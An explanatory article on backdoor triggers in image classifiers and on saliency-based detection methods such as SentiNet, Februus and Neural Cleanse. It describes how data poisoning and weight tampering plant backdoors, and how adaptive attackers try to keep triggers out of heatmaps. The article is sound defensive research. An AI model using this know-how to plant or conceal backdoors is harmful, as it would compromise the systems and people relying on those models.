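# Detecting neural network backdoor triggers with saliency and attribution, and the triggers that evade detection

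## Backdoors, triggers and attribution maps

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs correctly, but when a photograph contains the trigger, it outputs the target class, which the attacker chose beforehand. In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a traffic-sign recogniser to label stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. They put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

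Some defences look for triggers with attribution maps, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. If the trigger caused the output, the highest scores should fall on the trigger. How reliably this holds depends on the kind of trigger and the method used to compute the scores.

### How a backdoor enters a model

A neural network computes its output from the input and a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Anyone who can influence the examples or the weights can plant a backdoor.

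The most studied way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. The attacker adds images that carry the trigger to the training set, usually labeled as the target class, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that class during ordinary training. The attacker doesn't need to run the training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes poisoned images left on the internet for a model builder to collect. In "clean-label" attacks the labels are correct, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong.

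An attacker can also alter the weights of a finished model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists tampered checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), malicious participants in collaborative training, and single bits flipped in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Inspecting the training data does not help here, because the data may be clean.

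Many users download a pre-trained model and retrain its last few layers for their own task. A backdoor can survive this retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored recogniser of US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on only clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a comparison model derived from an original without a backdoor. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the comparison model lost only 2.5 percentage points.

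Checking an untrusted model's accuracy on held-out data does not reveal a backdoor, because the held-out set contains only clean inputs. The test measures clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly, but not the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from classes other than the target that the model assigns to the target class. In the 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. On traffic signs, the backdoored models averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, and more than 90% of triggered stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) starts from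 the same observation that clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor.

One network can hold two behaviours with little interference. Gu and colleagues picture this as two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector override the first network. The user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training can build the detector into the existing weights. In the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the image contained the trigger. Attribution methods might expose this kind of detector, provided the input contains the trigger that activates it.

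### The patch trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch pasted over part of the image. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write the triggered image as

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot \Delta$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ is the triggered one. $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, an array of the patch's colours. $M$ is the mask, an array of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets where the pattern goes and how opaque it is. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0.

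If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has brightness 1 at that spot, a mask value of $M = 1$ changes the pixel to 1, $M = 0$ leaves it at 0.2, and $M = 0.2$ changes it to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.36$, a faint blend. For a square patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, the mask is 1 at 400 of 50,176 pixels, less than 1% of the image.

The formula also covers triggers that spread a faint pattern over the whole image, using a mask with a small value at every pixel. It cannot describe a trigger that slightly warps the image, because warping moves existing pixels and no fixed $\Delta$ captures that.

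### How attribution maps assign scores

All the methods below start from the score $S_c(x)$ that the network gives to a class $c$ for an input $x$. This is usually the raw score before conversion to a probability, because the probability of one class can rise only because the scores of the others fall. The input has parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, which for an image are its pixel values. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution map as one number $R_i$ for each part, arranged in the shape of the input. To look for a trigger, a defender computes the map for the class that the model predicted.

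**The input gradient.** In a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight $w_i$ measures how strongly the score responds to pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. On this ground Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the map

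$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

taking the largest value over the three colour channels of each pixel. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The values describe tiny changes around the image at hand, and the absolute value discards the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

**Gradient times input.** Multiplying the signed derivative by the pixel value gives

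$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, since each unit of it returns more. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100. Gradient times input gives these contributions exactly in the linear case and estimates them in a deep network.

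**Integrated gradients.** Both maps fail where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. This $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is constant after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A gradient map could likewise miss a trigger that pushes the target score well into a flat region.

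Their remedy is to choose a neutral reference input $\bar{x}$, the baseline (for images, often a black picture), and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + a\,(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the full change in the output because the attributions always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

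The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline, as *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) also points out. Because of the factor $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, any pixel that equals the baseline scores exactly zero, so a black patch gets no attribution against a black baseline, however strongly it drives the output.

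**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the computation from the pixels to a late layer of a convolutional network, the type of network that scans an image with small learned filters. Each filter in the layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid recording where in the image that filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells of each grid, and this average becomes the weight of that feature map:

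$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values, which are likely to belong to other classes in the image. Finally, the method smoothly interpolates the small grid $L$ up to the size of the image.

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps. The first responds to a sticker in the lower right corner, the second to a dog that fills the left side:

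$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients of the target class score with respect to these cells be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are $\alpha_1 = 2.0/4 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.8/4 = -0.2$. The weighted sum and the heatmap are then

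$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.2\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.1 \\ -0.4 & 2.0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 2.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues turned heatmaps into regions by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum. Here that threshold is 0.3, so the region contains only the lower right cell and excludes the dog.

Grad-CAM can show a defender roughly where to look, but not the exact edges of a trigger. The toy grid exaggerates this limitation because a single cell covers a quarter of the picture, so the surviving region is that large even if the sticker is tiny. The networks in the 2016 experiments had 14 by 14 grids, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

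**Occlusion.** One can also skip derivatives altogether, cover part of the image and see what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this to find out which parts of a scene mattered for classification. With $m_i$ as a mask that is 1 on patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the score of the patch is

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x\cdot(1 - m_i)\big)$$

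Occlusion is an intervention, so it measures an actual change in the output, whereas a gradient only predicts one. It also needs no access to the model's internals. But it is slow, taking up to hours for a single image when the patches are small. Ancona and colleagues show that patch size also changes the attribution map, with the main subject standing out only under the larger patches. Because a grey square is an unusual input for a network, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, mentions filling the covered area with plausible content from a generative model.

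Several other methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap. DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients in a single backward step. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to groups of features. LIME hides random combinations of regions, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them,

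$$S_c(x \text{ with some regions hidden}) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden; the fitted weights $w_i$ are the attributions.

### What detection by saliency assumes

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), an early detector built on Grad-CAM, explicitly states two assumptions about the attacks it targets, and most saliency-based detection makes the same assumptions.

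One is dominance, meaning that the trigger must outweigh everything else in the image. This is a reasonable expectation because an attacker wants the trigger to work on many different pictures, so it has to override whatever they contain. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) examined vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use, and found that an active trigger draws nearly all of the model's attention away from the ordinary content. Covering other parts of a triggered image barely changed the encoder's output. However, a trigger can dominate as a whole without each of its pixels scoring high, and attackers can exploit this with triggers whose parts work only in combination.

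The other assumption is that the trigger occupies a small, connected region. Without this assumption, a bright area on the map is weak evidence of a trigger, because the main object in a clean photograph also appears as a large bright area. A small region is also easy to cut out and paste onto other images to see whether it changes their predictions. This test is unreliable for a large region, which changes the prediction by covering the image's contents, whether or not it contains a trigger.

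A trigger can dominate the output without being compact. In the encoder experiments, blended triggers, which cover much of the image, dominated it too. A defence that needs only dominance may catch such a trigger when one that looks for a compact hot spot misses it. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many classical defences work against reusable patches but perform poorly when the trigger varies from one input to the next.

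### What a defender may want to know

While the model is in use, the defender asks whether each input image contains a trigger. The detector has to run on every input, so its speed and its rate of false alarms on clean images both matter. Attribution maps are best suited to this question because each map describes one output for one input.

A buyer would like to know whether a model's weights contain a backdoor before deploying it, when there may be no triggered input to examine. A map of a clean image is of little use for this. In the Grad-CAM example, removing the sticker turns $A^1$ into a grid of zeros, which adds nothing to the heatmap whatever its weight, so the map looks like one from a model without a backdoor. Finding a small region that controls the prediction is not proof of a backdoor either, because Chou and colleagues also detected adversarial patches, printed patterns that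 fool networks nobody has tampered with.

A defender needs to know the trigger pattern in order to filter inputs or retrain the model to ignore it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) addresses the hard version of this problem, in which the defender has the network and a set of clean faces but no image that contains the trigger. The method first searches for a candidate trigger, then uses the result to test whether the network is backdoored.

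## Finding a trigger in an input from its salient region

A bright area on a heatmap may be a trigger or the main subject of a clean photograph, so a defender has to test the highlighted region. In the usual test, called the transplant test, the defender cuts the region out, pastes it onto clean images and counts how often the prediction changes to the one the model gave the original image. A trigger should change the prediction to the target class, while an ordinary feature, such as a dog's ear pasted onto a photograph of a truck, should leave it unchanged.

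SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues published in 2018 and revised in 2020, applies this test to each image a network receives. The defender needs access to the network's internals and a set of clean images, but no example of a trigger. The test doesn't depend on how the attacker gave the region its influence over the network's output, so it also catches adversarial patches.

### How SentiNet tests a region

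When a trigger in the corner of a photograph makes a backdoored network assign a face to the wrong person, Grad-CAM for the predicted class may highlight the face along with the trigger. To separate them, SentiNet first looks for other classes in the image. The selective search algorithm divides the image into segments along its edges and patterns, and the network classifies each segment on its own. SentiNet keeps the $k$ most confident predictions, excluding the class predicted for the whole image. The network should identify the person correctly from a segment that contains the face without the trigger. Chou and colleagues recommend a $k$ slightly above the number of classes in a typical image. Photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, contain about 1.5 classes each, so they set $k = 2$.

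SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class $y$ and for each proposed class $c$. It turns each heatmap into a mask $m$ by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum intensity. Subtracting one mask from another removes the area that the two classes share, which gives three candidate regions:

$$m_y, \qquad m_y \setminus m_{c_1}, \qquad m_y \setminus m_{c_2}$$

In the face example, $m_y$ covers the trigger and the face, and the mask for the person's real identity covers only the face, so subtracting the second mask from the first leaves the trigger.

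Next comes the transplant test. Let $X$ be the set of clean test images and $x' \oplus R$ an image from that set with the region $R$ pasted onto it. SentiNet counts how many of these images the network $f$ now assigns to the class of the suspicious input:

$$\text{Fooled}(R) = \#\{x' \in X : f(x' \oplus R) = y\}$$

For a small region this number is usually enough. To control for the occlusion that a large region causes, SentiNet pastes the same shape a second time, filled with an inert pattern such as random noise. If $N_R$ is the noise-filled shape, the second measurement is the network's average confidence in whatever it then predicts:

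$$\text{AvgConf}(R) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x' \in X}\text{conf}(x' \oplus N_R)$$

Suppose a region changes 96 of 100 predictions to $y$, and filling its shape with noise leaves an average confidence of 0.93. The noise covers the same part of each picture but hardly disturbs the network, so the region's content must have caused the changes. A region that covers most of a clean photograph might change 55 predictions, but if noise in its place lowers the confidence to 0.30, occlusion is the likelier explanation. A small region from a clean photograph might change only 3 predictions and leave the confidence at 0.94 when replaced with noise.

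Each input thus becomes a point with two coordinates, and triggered inputs cluster where both are high. A defender has no triggered inputs to train a classifier on, so SentiNet fits its boundary to clean images alone. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest clean point in each, and fits a curve to those points by least squares. A few clean points fall outside the curve, and their distances from it set the tolerance. SentiNet reports an attack when an input lies outside the curve by more than this tolerance.

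### Detection rates, and the trouble with road signs

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks published by other researchers. The first was a face recogniser with a trojan trigger, a square pattern that its makers derived from the network's neurons and planted by changing the trained model's weights. The second was the road-sign detector of Gu and colleagues, with a yellow flower as the trigger. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which they attacked with an adversarial patch that makes it classify images as "toaster".

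| Network | Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Trojan trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector | Flower backdoor | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet classifier | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet classifier | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet classifier | Printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

SentiNet's detection rates count only successful attacks. The trojan trigger made the face recogniser misclassify 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 365 of those. The toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of the picture, succeeded on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those. When an image contained two patches, the masks covered substantial parts of both 97.4% of the time, so the method still works when a trigger is in separate pieces, as long as each piece is salient. For the printed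 patch, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without the patch beside it. Single frames produced some errors, but a majority vote over ten frames classified the whole clean video correctly and rejected the attack.

The road-sign result is much weaker. SentiNet caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and raised a false alarm on 19 of 145 clean stop signs. At that rate, a car that passes a thousand clean signs for every triggered sign would get about 131 false alarms in between.

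Chou and colleagues think the likely cause is a coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM reads a 12 by 12 grid in the road-sign detector and a 16 by 16 grid in the face recogniser, so each cell in the detector covers nearly twice as large a share of the picture. The mask then takes in more of the trigger's surroundings. The flower was on the stop sign, just below the word "stop", so a larger mask also picks up part of the sign. Pasting this region onto another picture transfers evidence for a stop sign along with the flower, which can weaken the flower's effect and lower the Fooled count. The larger region also hides more of the picture underneath, which lowers AvgConf. Both changes move triggered signs towards the clean ones, and in the experiment the two groups did spread out and cross the boundary in both directions. However, the two networks differ in more than their grids, so the grid may explain only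 part of the gap.

Large triggers cause a related problem because, as a patch grows, its noise-filled copy hides more of each test image, until the region is hard to distinguish from an ordinary large object. Chou and colleagues found that partly transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image fell below the boundary while still fooling the network 90% of the time. They add that a large enough picture of a real toaster changes predictions in the same way, which makes it unclear whether a region of that size should count as an attack.

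The transplant test can also miss a small trigger that works only on certain classes, because pasting it onto images from other classes has no effect. Guo and colleagues point out that SentiNet tacitly assumes the trigger works whatever the original class. It also assumes that the trigger has recognisable edges, since the segmentation step has to cut it out.

SentiNet is fast enough for face recognition at a door but too slow for driving. Chou and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 seconds per image, assuming an efficient implementation of the network. Three quarters of that time goes to selective search, the algorithm that segments the image. Neural networks can segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and colleagues kept selective search because an attacker can manipulate where the networks place their segments.

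### Removing the region instead of judging it

A self-driving car approaching a stop sign has to act even if the sign carries a trigger, so it cannot simply reject the image. For such systems, Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, proposed deleting the salient region from every input and repainting the gap before the network classifies the image, without checking whether it contains a trigger. The deletion should remove any trigger that is present, and a clean image should still get the right label after repainting.

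Februus computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and replaces everything above a threshold with a box of neutral colour. Leaving the box in place lowers the network's accuracy by as much as 10%, so a generative model fills it in. This model is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while other networks, the discriminators, learn to tell its output from real photographs. Februus has two discriminators. One checks the whole picture for consistency, and the other checks only the repainted part. If $x$ is a clean training image, $M$ a mask that is 1 inside the removed box and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{x}$ the repainted image, training adjusts the generator to minimise

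$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M\cdot(\hat{x}-x)\big\|_2 \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{global}}(\hat{x}) + D_{\text{local}}(\hat{x})\big]$$

The first term measures how far the repainted area is from the original. The second rewards images that the discriminators classify as real, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Doan and colleagues trained the generator on clean images with grey boxes of random size in random places, because a defender does not know where a trigger will appear. The images need no labels, so they are easy to collect. Because the training images don't contain the trigger, the generator fills the gap with whatever usually belongs there.

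The threshold matters more in Februus than in SentiNet because Februus destroys whatever the mask covers. Doan and colleagues chose it once for each task using clean images, removing as large a region as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy under 2%. The resulting thresholds were between 0.5 and 0.8 of the maximum. SentiNet keeps everything above 0.15. It can use such a large mask because a region that turns out to be harmless only adds some computation.

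The original tests used triggers that would look natural in a scene, such as a Post-it note, a flag on a T-shirt and a facial tattoo. Before the defence was applied, every attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images.

| Task | Attack success rate after Februus | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR10) | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German traffic signs | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
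| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

Accuracy on triggered images also recovered, reaching 96.64% on the German signs, for example, which is higher than the accuracy on clean signs after the same treatment. This may be because Februus deletes the trigger on a triggered sign, while on a clean sign it deletes the part the network was relying on.

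Februus also runs fast enough for use in a car, taking between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task, whereas Chou and colleagues had estimated 2.5 seconds.

Larger triggers mainly reduced accuracy. On the German signs, when a Post-it note covered a quarter of the image, the attack still succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repainting, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the generator had to fill in too much of the sign. Accuracy began to fall when the trigger covered about 14% of the image.

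A trigger that worked only on certain people was harder to neutralise. Doan and colleagues built a face recogniser with a trigger meant to affect 50 of 170 people. It succeeded on 97.95% of triggered images of those 50, and Februus reduced this to 15.24%. Removing a larger region would have lowered the figure further but also reduced accuracy. Februus still has some value here because, unlike the transplant test, it does not need the trigger to work on anyone else's picture.

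Februus did much worse in later tests by another group. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) ran it on three backdoored networks. On a face recogniser with a trojan trigger, the attack still succeeded on 92.83% of triggered images. The researchers attribute this to the trigger being a fairly large square, of which Grad-CAM, cut at a fixed threshold, outlined only part. The rest stayed in the picture and still worked. On a traffic-sign network, attack success fell to 0.49%, but clean accuracy dropped from 99.97% to 77.02%. On a second face recogniser, attack success fell to 3.48%, but clean accuracy dropped from 93.30% to 75.56%.

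Zhou and colleagues' figures probably understate what Februus can do, since they were comparing it with their own method. A loss of 23 percentage points on clean traffic signs is far outside the 2% limit that Doan and colleagues used to set the threshold, so the two groups' configurations must have differed substantially. The failure on the large square is harder to dismiss, because a defender who sets the threshold on clean images cannot know how large the trigger will be, and a mask that fits a sticker will leave part of a bigger trigger behind.

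The groups also disagree about how well Februus handles triggers that occupy several parts of an input. Doan and colleagues tested a trigger made of separate pieces and found that it succeeded only 0.32% of the time after Februus. Zhou and colleagues pasted complete triggers at random positions and found that the attack still succeeded 28.50% of the time with two triggers and 50.90% with three. The difference in design may explain much of this gap, because removing some pieces of a single trigger can be enough to disable it, whereas Februus has to remove every complete copy.

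### Using the heatmap only to narrow a search

Since the outline of a Grad-CAM region is unreliable, a defender can use the heatmap as a rough guide and find the trigger's edges by intervention. Zhou and colleagues do this in their detector, the CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter. They draw a rectangle around the area where the heatmap exceeds 0.7 and enlarge it somewhat. The threshold does not have to be accurate, because the rectangle is only used to choose where the next step searches. They argue that the filter could work without Grad-CAM but would take longer.

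The search itself is a form of trial and error called differential evolution. It starts from 40 random rectangles, each described by four numbers: the position of its upper left corner (two numbers), its height and its width. In each round the algorithm makes a variant of every rectangle by adding a fraction of the difference between two others,

$$v = u + 0.3\,(u_1 - u_2)$$

and mixing the four numbers of $v$ with those of the original $u$. Whichever of the two scores higher goes into the next round. The search ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if the best score stops improving.

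The score combines two interventions with a penalty for size:

$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000\cdot\text{flag}(u) + 1000\cdot\text{flips}(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $\text{flag}(u)$ is 1 if covering the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. To get $\text{flips}(u)$, the algorithm pastes the contents of the rectangle onto ten clean images and computes the share whose prediction changes to the class of the suspicious input. The area of the rectangle is $s(u)$ and the area of the whole image is $S$.

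In one experiment, the trigger was a round British flag, 40 pixels across, on a face image of 160 by 160 pixels. A rectangle that fits the flag exactly has an area of 1,600, so the penalty is $1600^2/25600 = 100$. If covering the flag changes the prediction and pasting it changes the predictions for all ten clean images, the score is $1000 + 1000 - 100 = 1900$. An 80 by 80 rectangle around the flag has a penalty of 1,600 and scores at most 400, so the search shrinks the rectangle towards the flag. In a clean photograph, covering a 60 by 60 rectangle over the eyes might change the prediction, but pasting that region might change the prediction for only one of the ten images, giving a score of $1000 + 100 - 506 = 594$.

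The penalty builds in the assumption that triggers are compact. The first two terms add up to at most 2,000, and the penalty exceeds that on a 224 by 224 pixel image once the rectangle covers about 20% of it. If every rectangle scores below zero, the filter classifies the image as clean. It can still find a larger trigger if part of the trigger is strong enough to change predictions by itself. The constraint nearly disappears on small images because the penalty grows with the number of pixels in the image. On a 32 by 32 image, it reaches only 1,024 when the rectangle covers the whole image.

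The filter uses a last transplant test to determine whether the best rectangle contains a trigger. It pastes the rectangle onto clean images in its original position and reports a trigger if the network assigns more than 50% of them the class it predicted for the input. This percentage differed widely between clean and triggered inputs in all three networks, so the exact threshold mattered little. After filtering, the attack success rate was 0% on the traffic-sign network and on the face recogniser where Februus had failed, and 0.72% on the other face recogniser. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.75 percentage points. The attack success rate was 0% with two or three triggers in one image and 0.38% with triggers of random size.

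A careful search seems to account for part of the improvement. NEO, an earlier detector, also transplants regions, but it crops them at random and in a fixed size. In the same comparison, attacks on the traffic-sign network still succeeded 12.93% of the time with NEO, and clean accuracy fell from 99.97% to 73.69% because NEO flagged important parts of clean signs as triggers. The evolutionary filter also did worse with fewer rectangles. When Zhou and colleagues gave it 10 instead of 40, attacks on the traffic-sign network succeeded 15.49% of the time.

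The search requires a lot of computation. Scoring one rectangle takes eleven runs of the network, one for the covered image and ten for the pasted ones. Forty rectangles over 100 rounds take 44,000 runs for a single input, although one search that Zhou and colleagues show finished after 11 rounds, or about 4,800 runs. Februus needs one heatmap, one repainting and one further classification per input.

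The defender gets a close copy of the trigger. Zhou and colleagues pasted the recovered triggers onto two images per class, labeled the images correctly and briefly retrained the three networks on them. Attacks then failed on all three, even without the filter.

These tests of the filter covered only visible patches. Zhou and colleagues defend this by noting that fainter triggers often stop working when photographed, because distance, angle and lighting alter them. The argument is fair for road signs but does not apply to images that an attacker can submit as files.

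### Attackers who know about the defence

The makers of the backdoored networks in the SentiNet experiments had not tried to hide their triggers from a heatmap, so Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. In these tests, the attacker designed a patch for the ordinary ImageNet classifier.

Anyone who can alter the whole image can easily steer Grad-CAM. By adding noise to every pixel, Chou and colleagues produced a heatmap visually identical to one they had picked in advance. They set this result aside because SentiNet only claims to stop attacks confined to a small region. In the 2020 version, they explicitly place full-image changes outside the threat model and restrict the informed attacker to networks that nobody has tampered with.

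Noise across the whole image can disable a trigger as well as hide it from Grad-CAM. When Doan and colleagues added noise to triggered images and ran them through a backdoored network, the attack failed once the noise was strong enough to mislead Grad-CAM.

An attacker confined to a patch did much worse. When Chou and colleagues tried to make the heatmap light up in the lower right corner by changing pixels in the upper left, the bright area stayed near the changed pixels. They could shrink the heatmap over the patch, but the more it shrank, the less often the patch fooled the classifier. In a larger experiment, they designed patches to both fool the classifier and shrink the heatmap, and varied the weight given to each goal. For each weighting, they made 40 patches and tried each on 100 images. At the best weighting, only about 10% of attempts fooled the classifier while keeping the heatmap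 region's overlap to less than half of the patch.

SentiNet's other steps got less scrutiny. An attacker might try to corrupt the masks that SentiNet subtracts, for instance with a two-part patch in which one part suggests a second class but both are needed to produce the target class. Chou and colleagues thought this dependence would be hard or impossible to build, and left the question to others. They also thought a small patch was unlikely to control how selective search divides the rest of the picture, but they based this on inspecting the algorithm, not on an experiment.

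Hiding a patch tends to make it less effective because, in a network with fixed weights, a patch can raise the score for "toaster" only by exciting features that already count towards "toaster". These features also make the Grad-CAM heatmap bright, so muting them dims the heatmap and weakens the attack. The link is not strict, since 10% of attempts achieved both goals, but the attacker is limited to the features the network already has.

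A backdoor attacker has some influence over the model's weights. Guo and colleagues distinguish partial control, where the attacker influences only part of the training process, from full control, where the attacker trains the model. A company that outsources training to an untrusted firm gives that firm full control. The firm chooses the data, labels and training objective, so it can influence which features respond to the trigger and how they affect the output. The features driving the target class may therefore not produce a bright, compact spot on the saliency map. An attacker who trains or alters a model can also make its explanations misleading. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys such attacks.

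Doan and colleagues tested Februus against an attacker who controls training. They trained backdoored networks on Belgian traffic signs while trying to keep the trigger out of the Grad-CAM heatmap, and they varied how much the training emphasized this goal. A weak emphasis had little or no effect, and Februus still removed the trigger. With a strong emphasis, both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary signs fell. The network's average confidence in its predictions also fell below 20%, which would alert a buyer who checked it. Two other training methods produced similar trends.

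This is better evidence about backdoors than the patch experiments, but it covers only a few training methods, which the defenders devised themselves. Baniecki and Biecek describe altered models whose explanations change while their predictive performance stays about the same, so the loss of accuracy that Doan and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

A defender can avoid revealing the details of the test to the trainer in advance. Chou and colleagues considered that a backdoored network might respond to the inert pattern itself, which would spoil the control for occlusion. They propose choosing the pattern after the network arrives and checking that the network responds to it only weakly. On the face recogniser, a checkered pattern worked about as well as random noise. Both gave a detection rate of 99.2%, with false alarm rates of 0.5% for the checkered pattern and 0.3% for noise, so the defender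 has more than one pattern to choose from. The defender can also keep the clean test images secret. Neither precaution helps if the heatmap misses the trigger, because SentiNet transplants only what the masks contain.

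## Finding a backdoored model without a triggered input

SentiNet and Februus start from an image that may carry a trigger. A buyer vetting a model before use has only the model and some clean images. The buyer also doesn't know the target class, so the classic methods check each output class in turn and look for one that behaves differently from the rest.

### Searching for an unusually small pattern

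Pasting the trigger onto any image moves it into the target class. The smallest change that sends every image to that class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, whereas reaching another class usually takes a much larger change. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to detect backdoors by trigger inversion. For each class $t$, they search for the mask $M$ and pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

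$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(t,\; f((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|_1$$

The first term measures how far the network $f$ is from assigning the altered clean images to class $t$. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large patterns. During the search, Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ so that the pattern causes $f$ to assign more than 99% of the clean images to class $t$.

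The search yields one pattern per class, and an outlier test then checks whether any pattern is far smaller than the others. Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 15, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85. Their median is 71, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying this by a standard factor of 1.4826 gives 10.4. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation, which is $56/10.4 = 5.4$ for the smallest pattern and 1.1 for the next smallest. Wang and colleagues mark a class as a target if its mask size is below the median and its index is above 2.

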